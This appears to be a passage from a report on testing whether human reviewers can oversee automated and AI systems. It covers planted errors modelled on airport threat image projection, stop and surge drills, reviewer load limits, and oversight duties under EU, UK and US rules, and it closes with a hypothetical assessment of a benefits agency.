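An organisation that has hired reviewers or slowed its software still has to test whether people now catch errors and stop faults in time. Real failures are usually too rare to show this, so the organisation has to create artificial ones safely. It also has to keep testing, because the margin can disappear over a year without anyone deciding to remove it.

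### What airports have learned from planting false threats

Many airports use software called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of the bags that security screeners check. When a screener presses the alarm button, the software immediately shows whether the threat was planted. Airports use the results to measure performance and give feedback. They also hope that making threats less rare will help screeners find them.

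In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to pass the covert tests, so the images measure a relevant skill. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images. An organisation whose reviewers catch 90% of planted errors should therefore expect them to catch less than 90% of real ones.

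One possible reason is that some planted images look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport. About one planted image in six looked wrong, for example because a bomb lay at a different angle from the rest of the tray's contents. The effect was small. Without the badly aligned images, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

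Familiarity with the test images may matter more. Scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. High scores also make the test less useful for comparing screeners. About 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison while the average score was below 90%. Penalties such as compulsory retraining need a more reliable score, which took 214 images on average and 324 in the last six months. By then, 82% of screeners had seen too few. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends pooling results and using a large, representative library of threats.

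The airport's data did not show how often screeners raised false alarms. The study also did not compare screeners who saw planted images with those who did not, so it supports planting as a way to *measure* detection but does not show that it improves detection. Planting could do harm if a screener who learns that an alarm was not a planted threat assumes that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues recommend continuing covert tests partly for this reason.

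### Planting errors in a review queue

The public agency could add about six planted cases a day, equal to 3% of its reviewers' 192 daily referrals. Half should be wrongful suspensions and half correct ones, so that the agency can measure false alarms as well as misses. Collecting 100 results of each kind would take about seven weeks. If the team caught 80 of the 100 wrongful suspensions, its true detection rate would probably lie between 72% and 88%. Comparing the three reviewers with the same precision would take three times as long.

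The test also uses some of the spare capacity it is meant to protect. Six extra cases a day take about 35 minutes of reviewers' time and lengthen the average wait from 6.5 minutes to nearly eight.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, suggests planting invented failures, outputs known to be bad, and replays of near misses among reviewers' cases. For a past case, someone works out the right answer with plenty of time and help. Comparing that answer with what reviewers decide under their normal load shows which errors they miss. The agency's software would have to intercept each planted decision before it affected a claimant. Like airport screeners, reviewers should know that some cases are planted but not which ones.

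Planting dangerous cases can make reviewers more alert. If one real case in 1,000 is dangerous and another 3% are planted dangers, reviewers see about 30 times as many dangers as they would without planting. The test result then applies only while the planting continues. It also covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

### Drills for stopping, surges and manual work

The agency could test whether its supervisor can stop a faulty payment file by using a dummy file that the bank has agreed to reject. The drill should come without warning, sometimes at night or while a deputy is on duty. The agency should time it from when the fault appears on the screen until the bank confirms that it has held the file. If the supervisor never responds, the drill counts as a failure.

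A single success is weak evidence, but if a supervisor stops 29 dummy files in a row, the agency can be 95% confident that the success rate under those conditions is at least 90%. Each person's first drill deserves special attention because practice makes later ones faster.

For a surge exercise, the agency could replay an old surge on a copy of the system, with the tax records unavailable. Observers would note when someone realised that the cases had one cause, when that person asked for help, and when the helpers finished their first case. A few unannounced phone calls can test, with less effort, how quickly helpers could start. If each of three people on call can start within an hour 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three can do so only 51% of the time.

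Manual practice can also test for automation bias. The agency could give reviewers some randomly chosen cases without showing them the software's decision. If they would stop 60% of those payments but uphold 80% of similar suspensions when they can see the decision, the software is influencing them. That influence may be good or bad, so somebody has to check which decisions were right.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened when several AI agents worked on one task, why it happened, and where somebody could have intervened. Testers then record how accurate the reconstruction is and how long it takes. A reviewer may find each agent's log readable but still be unable to explain the agents' combined result.

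### What to track and how it can mislead

Tests happen occasionally, so managers also need measures they can watch every day.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest referral | Someone has waited too long | It stays low if reviewers rush, or if a manager uses up the reserve to help |
| Time spent per case | Reviewers may be hurrying | A case can stay open on screen during lunch, and an expert may be quick |
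| Override rate | Reviewers disagree with the system | A low rate can mean a good system or inattentive reviewers |
| Planted errors caught | Reviewers notice known kinds of error | The planted cases may be too easy or recognisable |
| Time busy | Little capacity remains | It counts activity, whether or not the checks are any good |

Combining the override rate with the catch rate on planted errors can remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose two agencies each lift 9% of suspensions, and neither lifts any by mistake. At the first, the software is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch nine errors in ten. At the second, it is wrong in 30% and they catch three in ten. The override rates are the same, but the first agency leaves 1% of cases wrongly suspended and the second leaves 21%. Each agency could plant errors to measure its catch rate, then divide 9% by that rate to get the software's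 error rate.

### Setting a load limit for each reviewer

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, overseers can be overloaded long before any particular failure gets past them. The paper recommends that organisations set each reviewer's limit separately for each level of risk and period of time, but gives no figures. An organisation can find its own limits by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch at different loads and setting each limit below the load at which detection falls.

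The paper's remedies for an overload include software that can slow the system or pause low-priority agents in seconds, and extra reviewers, who may take an hour to arrive. The software should act automatically, because a manager responsible for output has a reason to wait and hope the queue shrinks. Reviewers should also be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools or switch to manual work.

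### Why margins shrink in ordinary work

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In Rasmussen's model, an organisation goes out of business if it crosses one boundary, has an unacceptable workload if it crosses a second, and has accidents if it crosses a third. Managers move work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff move away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to push the organisation towards the third. Each small change seems sensible and usually does no visible harm, so people learn where the safety boundary was only after crossing it.

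The agency could drift this way if its referrals rose by one an hour each quarter. The average wait would rise from 6.5 minutes to about 8, 11, 16 and then 26. The first increase would add about two minutes and the fourth about ten, although each brings the same extra work. A manager who had seen the first two do little harm could therefore underestimate the effect of the fourth.

Woods's law of stretched systems makes the related claim that organisations use improvements to increase output or pace, so their systems keep operating near the limit of their capacity. If new software let the agency's reviewers each check 12 cases an hour instead of 10, their combined spare capacity would double from 6 to 12. If the law holds, the agency would soon send them more cases or cut a post.

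Anthropic's reports on Claude Code provide a partial test. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the agent worked nine times longer between interruptions after the company replaced most permission prompts with an automated check. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted the check submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, now runs three or four sessions at once. An agent the engineer left running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. produced three pull requests.

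This matches the law's prediction for output, but the longer runs are weak evidence because removing prompts lengthens the time between interruptions even if nobody does more work. The 25% figure is more relevant, although the customers who adopted the check may have been increasing their output anyway. Neither report measures how much spare time people had before and after. If output rose by 25% and review hours stayed the same, reviewers would have 20% less time for each pull request.

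Some of Vorwerck's examples suggest the opposite. The Nuro engineer still personally checks Claude's reviews of other people's code, and an engineer at the software company Gusto verifies each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Both engineers seem to have kept some attention for risky work. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their examples don't show how common this is.

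The law is also hard to disprove if any later increase in output counts as support. A fairer test would record how busy reviewers were before an improvement and a year after it. If they were less busy a year after it than before, that organisation would be a counterexample.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

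These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement arrangements.

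Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already bars organisations, with some exceptions, from letting an algorithm alone make decisions that significantly affect someone. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without properly informing them (Gore-Langton, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, 2026). Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The case began with a complaint that the French regulator received in 2020 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026), so an organisation may need to show what its reviewers did several years earlier.

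In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. That wording took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that for human involvement to be meaningful, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

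The ICO found that employers who receive many job applications often failed this test for some candidates. In its example, a manager studies the applicants whom software rates green and only glances at those rated red before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Such decisions can still be lawful, but the employer has to provide safeguards, including a way to contest the decision. In March, the ICO published a draft of its more detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation.

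The public agency's software suspends payments before anyone looks at them. Under the ICO's test, those suspensions would probably count as solely automated, however careful the later review is. That review could serve as one of the safeguards.

The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires an autonomous weapon to break off an attack, or get further human input, if it can't finish within the time and area its operators intended.

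| Rule | Time | Workload or staffing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A way to stop safely, with no time limit | Two people must usually confirm a remote biometric identification |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| UK test | Involvement must come before the decision takes effect | No limit, but the ICO considers the effect of high volumes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Limits on how long a weapon may continue an attack | Training, but no limit on workload |

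None of these rules limits how many cases a person may review in an hour or sets how much spare capacity a team must keep. An organisation could therefore comply on paper with too few reviewers. But general words such as "effectively" and "meaningful" allow a regulator to ask for evidence, and results from planted errors and drills would be much better evidence than a job description.

### A worked assessment of the agency

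Suppose an assessor tests the agency for seven weeks. Its team of three reviewers receives 24 referrals an hour and can check 28, after allowing for breaks. The agency set its standards before the tests began. All the results are hypothetical.

| Task | Standard | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a faulty payment file within 60 seconds | 99% | 26 of 30 drills | Fail |
| Start reviews promptly | Average wait under 30 minutes | 11 minutes | Pass |
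| Lift wrongful suspensions | 85% | 80 of 100 planted cases | Fail |
| Uphold correct suspensions | 95% | 96 of 100 planted cases | Pass |
| Clear the backlog from a four-hour surge of 60 referrals an hour | 8 working hours | 32 hours | Fail |
| Screen payments without the software | Practised in the last three months | Written plan, never practised | Fail |

Catching 80 of 100 planted errors instead of 85 could be bad luck, so the assessor compares busy and quiet periods. Reviewers caught 54 of 60 errors when fewer than four cases were waiting, but only 26 of 40 when four or more were. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance and suggests that longer queues make reviewers miss errors.

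Reviewers lift 19% of real suspensions. Combined with the results from planted cases, this implies that about one suspension in five is wrong and that the team upholds about eight wrongful suspensions a day. A fourth reviewer would cut the share of cases that arrive when four or more are already waiting from 40% to about 6%. If reviewers still caught errors at the same rates for short and long queues, they would catch about 88% overall and uphold four or five wrongful suspensions a day. The team would also clear the surge backlog in about seven hours.

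The verdict is "inadequate". The agency may keep suspending payments if it adds the fourth reviewer and automatically switches off the least urgent suspensions whenever four cases are waiting. It should send large payment files only with prior approval until the bank agrees to hold them for at least two minutes and the supervisor passes new drills. The reviewers must also practise the manual plan within a month.

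With a fourth reviewer, the team would be busy only 64% of the time, so a manager may soon suggest giving it more work. The assessor therefore requires a new round of planted errors before referrals rise above 26 an hour, before the agency removes a reviewer, and after every major software update.
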